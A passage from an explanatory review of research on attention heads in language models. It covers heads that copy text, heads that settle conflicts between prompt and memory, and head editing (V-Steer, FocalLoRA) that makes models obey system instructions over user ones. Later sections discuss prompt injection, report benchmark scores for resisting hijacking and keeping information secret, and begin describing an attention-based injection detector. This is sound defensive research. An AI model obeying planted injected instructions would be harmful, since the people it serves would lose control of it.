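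The heads also matter outside the test that identified them. On questions about recent news articles, masking them cut the F1 score of a Mistral model by 9.2 per cent in one condition and 23.1 per cent in another. On exam questions and arithmetic problems, masking made little difference when the model answered at once, but it hurt performance a lot when the model wrote out its reasoning first. This is probably because a model that reasons in writing has to repeatedly retrieve information from the question and its own earlier steps.

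*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) selected retrieval heads in Qwen and Gemma models on one set of prompts and masked them on another. This did more harm than masking the same number of heads in the same layers, which is a more closely matched control than random heads from anywhere in the model. In *HydraHead* (2026), ablating about 1 per cent of the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B, or four or five heads, made needle retrieval collapse. The important heads were scattered over many layers, so removing or keeping whole layers would not have isolated them.

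### Finding text without copying it

The retrieval score only detects literal copying. It misses a head that finds the relevant passage for an answer the model then puts in its own words. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured how much attention a head gives to the relevant passages while the model reads the question:

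$$Q(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} A_{ij}$$

Here *q* is the set of tokens in the question and *D\** is the set of tokens in the relevant passages. A head's score is the total attention each question token gives to the relevant passages, averaged over the question's tokens. If the three tokens of a short question give the relevant passage weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the head's score is 0.4. The scoring used about 70 examples from a test of how well chat assistants remember long conversations, instead of artificial needles.

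In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the top 32 of these query-focused heads led to almost complete failure on the needle test. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though they had been chosen using that test. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that query-focused heads locate the passage early and many copying heads then depend on the result. If so, the remaining copying heads could make up for the masked ones, but masking the query-focused heads would affect them all.

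Zhang, Yin and colleagues also used the heads' attention to pick out relevant passages, without changing the model. In the attention steering tests on HotpotQA, the researchers had to mark the relevant facts themselves, whereas this method finds them. Selecting heads helped, but a similar method that used every head still found most of the relevant passages. With 16 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the ten highest-scoring passages contained 91.8 per cent of the relevant ones, compared with 85.3 per cent when every head was used. On a second task, checking claims about books, the top five contained 97.0 per cent with the same 16 heads and 95.4 per cent with all heads.

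*DySCO* (2026), a method that adjusts attention while a model generates text, uses query-focused heads because they transfer well between subjects and tasks. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identified another group, "contextual heads", which influence how much attention a model gives to relevant text. These heads are mainly in the middle and late layers, while copying heads are spread across all layers.

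### Reading in one language and answering in another

Patel and colleagues ran the needle test in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. Between 41.5 and 57.6 per cent of each model's retrieval heads qualified in all five languages, and 12.0 to 25.9 per cent qualified in only one.

They then wrote the needle in English and asked for the answer in another language. One needle recommends an espresso in the evening. A head's score increases if it attends most to "evening" while the model writes the German word "abends". Patel and colleagues call the high-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads. A second language model matched words in the answer to words in the needle. In a check against human annotation, 67 per cent of its matches were right and it found 89 per cent of the true matches, so the scores are somewhat noisy.

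The next table shows how masking 25 heads affected the percentage of arithmetic word problems the model answered correctly. Each question and its answer were in the same language, so the model didn't have to translate.

| Model | Language | No masking | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 73.2 | 69.2 | 56.0 | 3.6 |
| | Average of four | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
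| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 33.6 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 |
| | Average of four | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |

Masking the transition heads did the most damage, but much of it had little to do with retrieval. Patel and colleagues examined multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5 7B got right normally and wrong under both kinds of masking. In German, the model produced repetitive or meaningless text in 64 per cent of these cases without the transition heads, compared with 13 per cent without the retrieval heads. The transition heads are not selective for carrying facts between languages, because removing them can also stop a model from writing coherent German or doing arithmetic in English. Depth may also explain some of the difference, because in Qwen2.5 7B the top transition heads are mostly in the middle layers and the top retrieval heads are mostly near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the retrieval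 heads did more harm than masking the transition heads when the model had to extract answers from Chinese or German passages in one benchmark.

The groups overlap more than chance would predict, but mostly consist of different heads:

| Groups compared | Model | Heads in common | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and query-focused | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 1.0 |
| | | 32 of 64 | 4.0 |
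| Copying and contextual | Llama 3.2 3B | 5 of 20 | 0.6 |
| Copying and transition (English) | Qwen2.5 7B | 10 of 25 | 0.8 |
| | | 26 of 50 | 3.2 |

The overlap grows with longer lists, which suggests that the methods agree better on which heads are involved than on which matter most.

### The active heads change from token to token

All these scores are averages over many prompts, so they hide some variation. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long texts, Wu and colleagues had already found that 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads copied only certain tokens in certain contexts.

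Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test to each token separately. Their needles were random strings of letters and digits, which the models could not have seen in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once.

Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that copy most often on average. They measured similarity as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 with a list of 100 heads. They conclude that the active heads are not just a changing selection from a slightly larger fixed group.

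Their figures support a different reading. Similarity has to fall as the list grows, because a list of 100 contains far more heads than are active at one token. If the list included every active head, the similarity would be the number of active heads divided by 100, which is 0.130 for Llama 3.1 8B. The measured value is very close.

| Model | Heads | Active at a token, on average | Active at least once | Similarity to top 100 | Highest possible |
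|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | 0.124 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | 0.180 | 0.202 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

If both averages cover the same tokens, the top 100 heads include about 95 per cent of the active heads in Llama 3.1 8B, about 90 per cent in Qwen3 8B and nearly all of them in the other three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 20 alone include roughly two thirds. So the active heads change from token to token, but mostly within a fixed set of about 100 in each model.

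Lin and colleagues also argue that other heads cannot replace the active ones. For each token, they ran the model once, noted which heads were copying, switched those off and had the model write the token again. Accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to zero. Switching off an equal number of heads from the fixed list, or of random heads, reduced accuracy much less. But this comparison strongly favours the active heads. Lin and colleagues chose heads that were already attending to the token the model was about to write, and over a whole answer they switched off many more different heads than the 13 in a fixed set. The scoring was also strict, since one wrong character in the random string counted as a failure.

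The difference between predicting heads at each step and using a fixed list was smaller in a practical test. Lin and colleagues used the attention of five heads to decide which parts of the text a model could see while it answered HotpotQA questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score was 0.559 with heads predicted at each step, 0.510 with five fixed heads and about 0.37 with random heads, so the fixed list gave most of the benefit. In three other models, the advantage of predicted heads over fixed heads was below 0.02, and in Llama 3.2 3B the fixed heads did better.

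### Memory heads and context heads

Finding a statement in the prompt does not settle whether the model will use it. To study this, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" A model can answer "London" from the prompt or "Warsaw" from memory. (Conflicts between two instructions are a separate problem.)

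They used direct logit attribution to find heads that favoured one city over the other. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, they took one head that promoted the memorised answer and multiplied its values by −0.7, so that it pushed against that answer. Over 62,992 prompts, answers from the prompt rose from 26 to 86.2 per cent, and memorised answers fell from 43 to 4 per cent. Strengthening the same head raised memorised answers only to 50 per cent.

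Despite these results, the head seems to recall places rather than act as a general switch between prompt and memory. Its main outputs were geographical words, and when Yu and colleagues tested the same edit on facts about companies, people and dates, the share of answers from the prompt went down.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, proposed a more general account in which late layers contain memory heads, which recall stored facts, and context heads, which fetch facts from the prompt. Conflicts arise, on this account, where the outputs of the two are combined. To find these heads, they first used gradients to score how sensitive the model's loss was to each head's output. They did this for both the stored answer and the prompt's answer, and ranked the heads by the difference between the two scores. They took the top 5 per cent on each ranking as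 the memory heads and the context heads, which gives 60 of each among GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads.

For their editing method, PH3, they replaced the gradients with a form of activation patching. They corrupted the prompt by putting an unknown-word token in place of the false capital. Then they ran the original prompt with every head fixed at its normal output except one, which got its output from the corrupted prompt. The head's context score is

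$$S_c(h) = \left[p(a_c) - p(a_m)\right]_{\text{original}} - \left[p(a_c) - p(a_m)\right]_{\text{patched}}$$

where *a<sub>c</sub>* is the answer in the prompt and *a<sub>m</sub>* is the memorised one. If patching a head cuts the probability of "Rome" from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises "Paris" from 0.3 to 0.4, the head scores 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. To make a model rely more on the prompt, Jin and colleagues set the lowest-scoring heads to zero. A similar score for the memorised answer served the opposite purpose. They chose the share of heads to prune on separate development examples.

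On average across eight models, pruning raised use of memory from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, or use of the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. The table gives results for three of the models and compares pruning with telling the model which source to use.

| Model | Goal | Unedited | Told in the prompt | Heads pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Use memory | 59.2 | 12.5 | 97.9 |
| | Use the prompt | 40.8 | 87.5 | 68.9 |
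| GPT-J | Use memory | 37.5 | 29.8 | 93.3 |
| | Use the prompt | 62.5 | 64.5 | 99.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Use memory | 46.3 | 36.0 | 98.1 |
| | Use the prompt | 53.7 | 96.6 | 97.4 |

Pruning heads was clearly better than giving an instruction at making these models use memory, because the instruction backfired. An instruction worked better than pruning at making GPT-2 XL use the prompt, and about as well in Llama 2 7B. Heads chosen using facts about capitals also worked on other facts, but less consistently. When Jin and colleagues pruned them to make GPT-2 XL rely more on memory about which country a place belongs to, its use of memory rose only from 37.2 to 50.9 per cent.

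Jin and colleagues note that the pruned heads may have other functions and that they did not measure what else the models lost. Their account may also be incomplete, because part of the conflict may be resolved before the late heads act. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) found that when a prompt names an entity in text, attention from the entity's name to the surrounding context suppresses recall in the feed-forward layers early in the model.

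### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the conflict is presented differently. They compared prompts in which one sentence gives a false capital with prompts in which a paragraph supports the false claim with made-up evidence. The table shows how the probability of each answer changed in a Gemma model when they removed one of the four leading heads.

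| Head (layer, number) | Prompt's answer: one sentence | Prompt's answer: paragraph | Memorised answer: one sentence | Memorised answer: paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call all four heads context heads because removing them makes the model more likely to give the prompt's answer, although in Jin and colleagues' terms such a head would be a memory head. For two of the four, this effect reversed. For example, removing head 9, 3 would make the model rely more on the prompt when it is a single sentence, but less when it is a paragraph.

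This is a small sample, from one model and one set of facts, and part of the reversal may not come from the heads' roles. With a persuasive paragraph, the model almost always gives the prompt's answer, so nearly any damage to the model will make that answer less likely and the memorised one more likely. Li and colleagues found this pattern when they removed whole attention or feed-forward blocks. Removing almost any block made the memorised answer more likely when the prompt used a paragraph, and less likely when the prompt contained no conflict. Only 6 of the 26 attention blocks raised the memorised answer in all three conditions when removed. Comparing each head with random heads in the same layer would show how much of the reversal is specific to that head.

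Edits also interfered with each other. In paragraph conflicts, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03 before any heads were removed. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten helped when removed alone.

### How one head can carry both influences

Li and colleagues attribute these results to what they call superposition, in which a single head can hold both a stored fact and a rule for copying from the prompt. The head's output depends on its input from earlier layers. They show that this is possible in a toy transformer with two layers of one head each, which must both recall facts and continue repeated patterns, as induction heads do.

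In the toy model, the first head marks each token with the one before it. The second head can attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current word, in which case it copies that token, or to the subject of a fact, in which case it writes the stored answer. Let *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> be its attention scores for the two positions, and *C*<sub>3</sub> and *C*<sub>4</sub> the strengths with which it writes the copied token and the fact. The model gives the stored fact if

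$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the copied token if the left side is larger. Suppose *C*<sub>1</sub> = 2, *C*<sub>2</sub> = 1, *C*<sub>3</sub> = 1 and *C*<sub>4</sub> = 2 (the numbers are invented). The left side is 7.4 and the right side 5.4, so the model copies from the prompt.

Removing the first head stops the second from detecting the token it was going to copy, so the attention score for that position drops from 2 to 0. The left side falls to 1, and the second head now writes the stored fact. Someone who had tested the heads one at a time would have classed both as context heads, because both contributed to copying. Removing both to favour memory would then also remove the head that supplies the memorised answer once the first is gone.

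The toy model shows that such a head can exist, and Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce one in a simplified setting. They do not separately identify the two functions in a head of a real language model.

### Running the model twice

Their remedy is a method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice". It first strengthens or weakens each head and scores the head by how much this raises the probability of the desired answer. It then keeps only heads that do no harm in any type of conflict and selects those with the highest total scores, typically five. Four examples are enough for this step.

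The model then runs twice on each prompt. In the first run, JuICE saves the outputs of the chosen heads without changing anything. In the second, it adds a multiple of each saved output to what the head now produces:

$$a_h^{\text{new}} = a_h^{(2)} + \beta_h\, a_h^{(1)}$$

The multiplier *β<sub>h</sub>* is negative for heads that JuICE weakens and positive for those it strengthens. In an ordinary edit, changing an early head alters a later head's output, and the edit then removes or scales that altered output. JuICE instead subtracts the output the later head produced before any head was changed.

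In the toy example, ignoring all other tokens, the second head splits its attention 0.73 to 0.27 between the copied token and the fact in the first run. It adds 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 to the copied token and 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 to the fact. In the second run, with the first head's output cancelled, the split reverses, and the second head adds 0.27 to the copied token and 1.46 to the fact. Subtracting the output saved from the first run leaves −0.46 for the copied token and 0.92 for the fact, so the model gives the fact. Setting both heads to zero would have left both at zero.

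Li and colleagues tested JuICE on six kinds of fact. The table shows the percentage of times the models gave the correct memorised answer, averaged over the six kinds. The single-run version uses the same kind of head selection but edits the heads as the model runs.

| Model | Conflict in the prompt | Unedited | PH3 | Single run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 78.1 | 61.2 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
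| | One sentence | 11.3 | 41.1 | 59.4 | 75.3 |
| | Paragraph | 0.2 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 82.5 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| | One sentence | 25.9 | 82.0 | 74.4 | 82.5 |
| | Paragraph | 0.2 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |

In Llama 2 7B, PH3 did almost as well as JuICE when the conflict was a single sentence, the case PH3 was designed for. JuICE's lead was larger when the conflict was a paragraph, and both parts of JuICE seem to contribute to that lead. The single-run version already beat PH3, probably because it used heads that were consistent across types of conflict, and the second run added another 12 points in Llama 2 7B and 21 in Gemma. JuICE also worked in the other direction. On five tests where the right answer was in the prompt, it raised Llama 2 7B's average from 34.9 to 66.6 per cent, compared with 51.9 for PH3.

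### Is it a fixed set of heads?

The success of JuICE is some evidence for a fixed set of heads. Li and colleagues chose the heads using only examples about capitals, and the same heads also worked for athletes, authors and companies. A few heads in each model therefore consistently affect whether it relies on the prompt or its memory, though they may not include the heads with the largest effects on one kind of prompt. This makes them good places to intervene, but it doesn't show that they normally determine which source the model uses.

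*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) makes it less likely that a single set of heads decides whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models, examining answers rather than heads. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8b, putting 128 tokens of unrelated text between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29 to 93 per cent, but the same text lowered it in several Qwen and Ministral models. The researchers conclude that the balance between memory and prompt is not a stable property of a model.

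In the earlier studies of heads, Llama 2 7B's use of memory rose from 46.3 to 95.5 per cent of cases when Jin and colleagues had the false sentence rewritten as a short document. Li and colleagues' paragraphs had the opposite effect, and the share of cases in which the same model gave the correct memorised capital fell from 22.3 per cent to zero. The made-up evidence in their paragraphs may explain the difference. If small changes in a prompt can reverse the outcome, a ranking of heads from one template will partly reflect that template.

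Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied conflicts between facts in a model's memory. They trained four models on invented biographies, some of which gave the same person two different universities, and then tried to change which university the model named. Editing selected heads worked better than editing whole attention layers, but both were much less effective for real people and events than for invented ones. They found no heads dedicated to resolving conflicts in general. Heads that supported just one of the competing facts were common for invented people and much rarer for real ones. These conflicts don't involve the prompt, so the result only suggests what might hold for conflicts that do.

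Many heads could also contribute to a single decision. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes work by Minder and colleagues, who trained models to choose between the prompt and memory and found a single direction in one layer that controls the choice. If models without that training have a similar direction, different heads could influence the choice on different prompts by pushing along the same direction.

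To find and copy text, a model can use a largely fixed pool of heads, about a tenth of those in Llama 3.1 8B, with a dozen or so active at a typical token. When the prompt conflicts with stored knowledge, the set of heads that determines which one the model uses depends on the input. Some heads have the same effect across several types of conflict, but others that look just as important on one type of prompt have the opposite effect on another. Anyone who edits heads to make a model rely on its prompt, or ignore it, would need to test them on every type of conflict the model is likely to encounter.

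## Do particular heads decide which of two conflicting instructions wins?

A prompt can also contain two conflicting instructions. Suppose a company gives its chatbot the system instruction "answer in English" and a user writes "answer in French". Developers want models to apply an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the user's message, and the user's message outranks earlier conversation and text from tools. The chatbot should therefore answer in English. The hierarchy is also a security measure against prompt injections, which are instructions that someone plants in a source such as a web page or email. A model that ranks its sources correctly would ignore them.

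Many open models are bad at prioritizing conflicting instructions. On Control Illusion, a 2025 benchmark by Geng and colleagues that tests conflicts between system and user instructions, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the system instruction in only 7 to 11 per cent of cases. Researchers can raise this to about 80 per cent by editing the heads in which the user's text outweighs the system's. But they choose the heads separately for each prompt, and have not shown that the heads are few or that the same ones recur.

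### Which instruction contributes to the first token

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied Llama 3.1 8B with about 120,000 prompts, each with a task and two opposing demands about language, length or keywords. In some prompts, one demand came from the system and the other from the user, and the system's was the primary instruction. In others, both demands were in the user's message, and the primary instruction was the one with more social standing, for example from a claim that most professionals in a survey followed it.

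For each prompt, Zeng used direct logit attribution to measure each instruction span's contribution, summed over all heads, to the score of the model's first output token. Zeng counted a conflict as detected when one span raised that score and the other lowered it.

| Percentage of prompts | System against user | Majority against minority |
|---|---|---|
| Primary instruction contributes at least as much as the other | 6.5 | 71.0 |
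| Conflict detected | 25.6 | 16.4 |
| Primary instruction wins, as a share of detected conflicts | 10.9 | 71.7 |

The model detected more conflicts between system and user instructions than between majority and minority ones, but it rarely resolved them in the system's favour. It detected a conflict and followed the system instruction in about 3 per cent of all system–user prompts. The equivalent figure for the majority's instruction was 12 per cent.

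The measure has a flaw that could affect these rates. Zeng divided each span's contribution by the sum of the two, which reverses the signs when the sum is negative. If the system span adds 1 to the token's score and the user span subtracts 3, the shares are −0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt counts as a win for the user even though only the system span supported the token. The first token is also weak evidence of the outcome in some conflicts, such as whether an answer will have more than ten sentences or fewer than five.

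Zeng also trained probes to predict which instruction the response would obey. The probes scored above 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Their performance rose until about layer 10 of 32. The probes for three kinds of social conflict relied on similar directions in the model's internal state, but the probe for system–user conflicts relied on a different one. The model therefore does not seem to represent every kind of priority in the same way.

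Zeng tried to strengthen system instructions with the social direction, but failed. The method added the average difference between majority–minority and system–user prompts to the model's state at layer 12. When the system demanded the word "like" at least ten times and the user wanted it fewer than twice, strong steering produced 20 uses. With the roles reversed, the same steering produced 339, so it favoured repetition whether the system or the user asked for it. Zeng ran only a few case studies, and in one of them a random vector of the same length also moved the model towards the system's demand.

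### How V-Steer works

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, turned span attribution into an editing method called V-Steer. An operator marks the instruction that should win and the one that conflicts with it. The method then has four steps:

1. The model reads the prompt once and stores the keys and values for every position, as it normally would. This pass also gives its most likely first token, which is "Je" if it is about to answer in French.
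2. For each head, V-Steer computes how much the system span and the user span contribute to the score of "Je". These are *D*<sub>sys</sub> and *D*<sub>user</sub>.
3. It selects every head in which *D*<sub>user</sub> exceeds *D*<sub>sys</sub> by more than a small margin.
4. In the selected heads, it multiplies the stored values of the system span by 3.5 and those of the user span by 0.25. The model then writes its answer from the edited values.

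Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one head the system span contributes −0.4 to "Je" and the user span contributes +0.8. V-Steer selects this head. If the head's attention weights stay the same, the edit changes the contributions to −1.4 and +0.2. Their sum falls from +0.4 to −1.2, so "Je" becomes less likely.

V-Steer scales the values at one position without changing any other position's contribution, whereas attention steering has to take weight from some positions to give it to others. V-Steer is also faster, because it edits the values once, while attention steering has to intervene at every new token. Llama 3.1 8B took 10.3 milliseconds per token without steering, 10.4 with V-Steer and 24.7 with attention steering.

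### What V-Steer achieves

The next table shows the percentage of cases in which each model obeyed the system instruction on Control Illusion. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the system message telling the model to always follow the constraint.

| Model | Wording of the instructions | Unsteered | Emphasised in the prompt | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Short | 6.8 | 10.8 | 83.5 |
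| | Detailed | 10.8 | 18.2 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Short | 10.1 | 11.8 | 74.2 |
| | Detailed | 8.9 | 8.7 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Short | 14.2 | 31.7 | 83.2 |
| | Detailed | 17.8 | 25.3 | 74.9 |

V-Steer can also reverse a model's preference. Llama 3.1 8B followed a demand attributed to a chief executive over one attributed to an intern in 42.1 per cent of cases, but in only 14.9 per cent when the researchers boosted the intern's demand and suppressed the executive's. The edit favours whichever span the operator marks, so its success does not show that the selected heads represent the ranking of system and user.

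IHEval is a broader and more realistic benchmark. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B, first when the two instructions agree and then when they conflict. In the last column, the prompt also included a reminder of the order of priority.

| Test | Instructions agree | Conflict, unsteered | V-Steer | V-Steer and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following rules, one turn | 71.1 | 14.5 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
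| Following rules, several turns | 68.1 | 20.1 | 64.5 | 62.9 |
| Classifying text | 96.9 | 0.1 | 34.1 | 99.2 |
| Resisting hijacking | 66.2 | 19.2 | 58.7 | 65.9 |
| Keeping information secret | 64.1 | 11.3 | 19.4 | 42.4 |
| Tool use (two tests) | 7.9 and 0.0 | 7.8 and 0.0 | 4.3 and 0.0 | 0.1 and 11.0 |
| Average of all nine tests | 55.6 | 11.3 | 38.3 | 47.6 |

The reminder alone raised the average only to 14.4. On classification it scored 8.4 alone and 99.2 with V-Steer, so the two together can do much better than either alone. V-Steer did not help with tool use, the case that matters most for protecting agents from planted text. But the model also failed these tests when the instructions agreed, so the cause may be the format of the tool messages rather than the conflict. On three of four models, V-Steer with the reminder beat a method that trains the model on conflicts, by 0.4 to 1.7 points.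 On the fourth, Qwen2.5 7B, it lost by 8.8 points.

### What V-Steer costs

Ordinary benchmarks contain no conflicting instructions to mark, so the researchers measured the effect on general ability with a cruder version that boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.1 to 57.6. IFEval fell from 82.4 to 80.1, and a set of reasoning tasks from 69.6 to 67.7. The precise version would probably lower scores less, because the crude one suppresses the user's question. With much weaker suppression, the MMLU score was 64.2 and the model still followed the system message in 60.6 per cent of conflicts.

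The precise version also had side effects. When the instructions in IHEval agreed, it lowered the average only from 55.6 to 53.6, but it lowered resistance to hijacking from 66.2 to 57.6 and secrecy from 64.1 to 56.6. A defence that weakens security when instructions agree would need some way to detect conflicts, so that it switches on only when they occur.

High security scores can also be misleading. In a test of different settings with 30 examples per task, resistance to hijacking rose from 30 per cent at the weakest boost to 90 per cent at the strongest, while classification scores fell from 95 to 27 per cent. Zeng and colleagues explain that some hijacking attempts failed only because the model no longer wrote coherent text.

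### Does the choice of heads matter?

Zeng and colleagues applied the same edit to different sets of heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They counted an output as collapsed if it repeated the same five-token sequence more than twice. The table shows averages across their four Control Illusion settings.

| Heads edited | System instruction obeyed (%) | Collapsed outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – |
| Selected by span attribution | 82.0 | 0.02 |
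| Selected using gradients | 82.4 | 0.02 |
| All | 83.0 | 0.29 |
| Random half | 61.6 | 0.35 |
| All except those selected by span attribution | 9.8 | 0.38 |

Editing every head worked slightly better than editing only the selected ones but caused collapse about 14 times as often. That difference in collapse is the main argument for selecting heads, but it is weak. About 3 outputs in 1,000 collapsed with every head edited, compared with 1 in 5,000 with only the selected heads edited, so the ratio may depend on a handful of outputs.

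The bottom row is more striking. Editing the heads that V-Steer had left out barely helped, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that their method finds the heads that drive the conflict. But the selection rule partly guarantees this result. If attention stays the same, the edit changes a head's direct contribution to the token the model was about to write by

$$2.5\,D_{\text{sys}} - 0.75\,D_{\text{user}}$$

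In most of the heads that V-Steer leaves out, *D*<sub>sys</sub> is at least as large as *D*<sub>user</sub>. If *D*<sub>sys</sub> is positive in such a head, the edit makes the unwanted token more likely. For example, if both spans contribute 0.2 to "Je", the edit raises their total from 0.4 to 0.75. Editing these heads would therefore probably work badly even if they had no special role in handling conflicts. The result still shows that contributions to a single token predict the edit's effect on a whole response, which was not guaranteed.

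The comparison also does not show whether the selected heads are a small subset. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many heads V-Steer selects, so the random half may contain more or fewer heads than the selected set. V-Steer probably edits more heads than it selects, because in Llama 3.1 8B four heads share each set of values, and V-Steer edits the shared values if it selects any of the four. Selecting a quarter of the heads at random would edit 68 per cent of the value sets, and selecting half would edit 94 per cent.

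Zeng and colleagues also do not report how often the same heads recur across prompts. Their closest evidence is a map of the difference between the system's and the user's contributions in each head. The map looked almost the same after they added the sentence telling the model to obey the system. This helps to explain why emphasis did so little, but it is limited evidence of recurrence because the two prompts differed by only one sentence. They leave it to future work to determine whether the heads form a stable circuit for ranking instructions.

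V-Steer also has a version that finds the conflicting spans automatically, on the assumption that some heads attend mainly to the system's text and others to the user's. It sorts the heads in one layer into two groups by where they attend. With this version, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system 34.2 per cent of the time on short instructions, compared with 82.9 per cent when V-Steer used the two whole messages. This suggests that heads don't divide neatly by source, at least in a single layer.

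When the researchers changed attention weights instead of values, in either the selected heads or all heads, the models followed the system instruction in 58 to 79 per cent of cases. In every setting, this was less often than with V-Steer.

### Training only the conflict-sensitive heads

*Don’t Forget the Enjoin*, a 2025 conference paper by Shi, Wan and colleagues, introduced FocalLoRA, a method that tries to find a fixed set of heads and train them. It compares each head's attention on prompts with and without a conflict and selects the heads whose attention changes most. It then uses LoRA to add small trainable matrices only to those heads' query and key matrices, which determine where the heads attend, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training rewards attention to the system instruction. Shi and colleagues report that training 0.0188 per cent of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter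 Llama model, or about 1.5 million, improved its compliance with system instructions by 35.52 per cent.

A change in a head's attention is weak evidence that the head affects which instruction wins. The two kinds of prompt contain different words, so a head that tracks any of those words may attend differently even if it has no effect on the outcome.

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, used a similar score and found that conflict-sensitive heads clustered around layers 18 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B and 19 to 23 in Qwen2.5 7B. They then trained the layers containing many of these heads, rather than the heads alone. In one system of cooperating Llama agents, this raised accuracy on medical questions from 29.2 to 34.8 per cent and a score for staying in role from 3.03 to 3.69 out of 5. Training random layers gave 31.3 per cent and 3.30, about two fifths of each gain.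 Training all layers gave 33.2 per cent, so training only the selected layers had a small advantage over training all of them.

FocalLoRA performed poorly in a test by other researchers. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, compared it with their own method, which uses reinforcement learning to train all of a model's weights. Their method aims to serve the user as well as possible while keeping compliance with the system prompt above a threshold. Another language model scored compliance from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores on conflicting instructions.

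| Model | Before training | FocalLoRA | HIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

FocalLoRA lowered compliance in all five models and made the answers less useful to the user in four of them. The smallest drops may be noise, since the test had only 200 prompts, about half of them with conflicts. Chen and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well and trained it directly on this kind of score, so the comparison is better evidence of whether FocalLoRA's benefit transfers to other models and data than of which method is better.

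Their measurements also suggest that a lack of attention to the system prompt isn't the main obstacle to compliance. In the Qwen3 1.7B heads that attended furthest back in the prompt, HIPO raised the share of attention on the system prompt from 82.2 to only 82.7 per cent, although compliance in conflicts rose from 0.56 to 0.70. These heads therefore attended strongly to the system prompt even before HIPO training, when the model often disobeyed it. Many heads put spare attention on the first tokens of a prompt, which may account for part of the high figure.

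### Detecting injected instructions with selected heads

Selected heads can also serve as an alarm. Attention Tracker, a detector that Hung and colleagues proposed in 2025, assumes that an injected instruction draws attention away from the user's task and towards the text that contains the injection. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this assumption in agents, which read long outputs from tools. The detector gives each head a focus score:

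$$F(h) = \frac{M_I(h)}{M_I(h) + M_D(h)}$$

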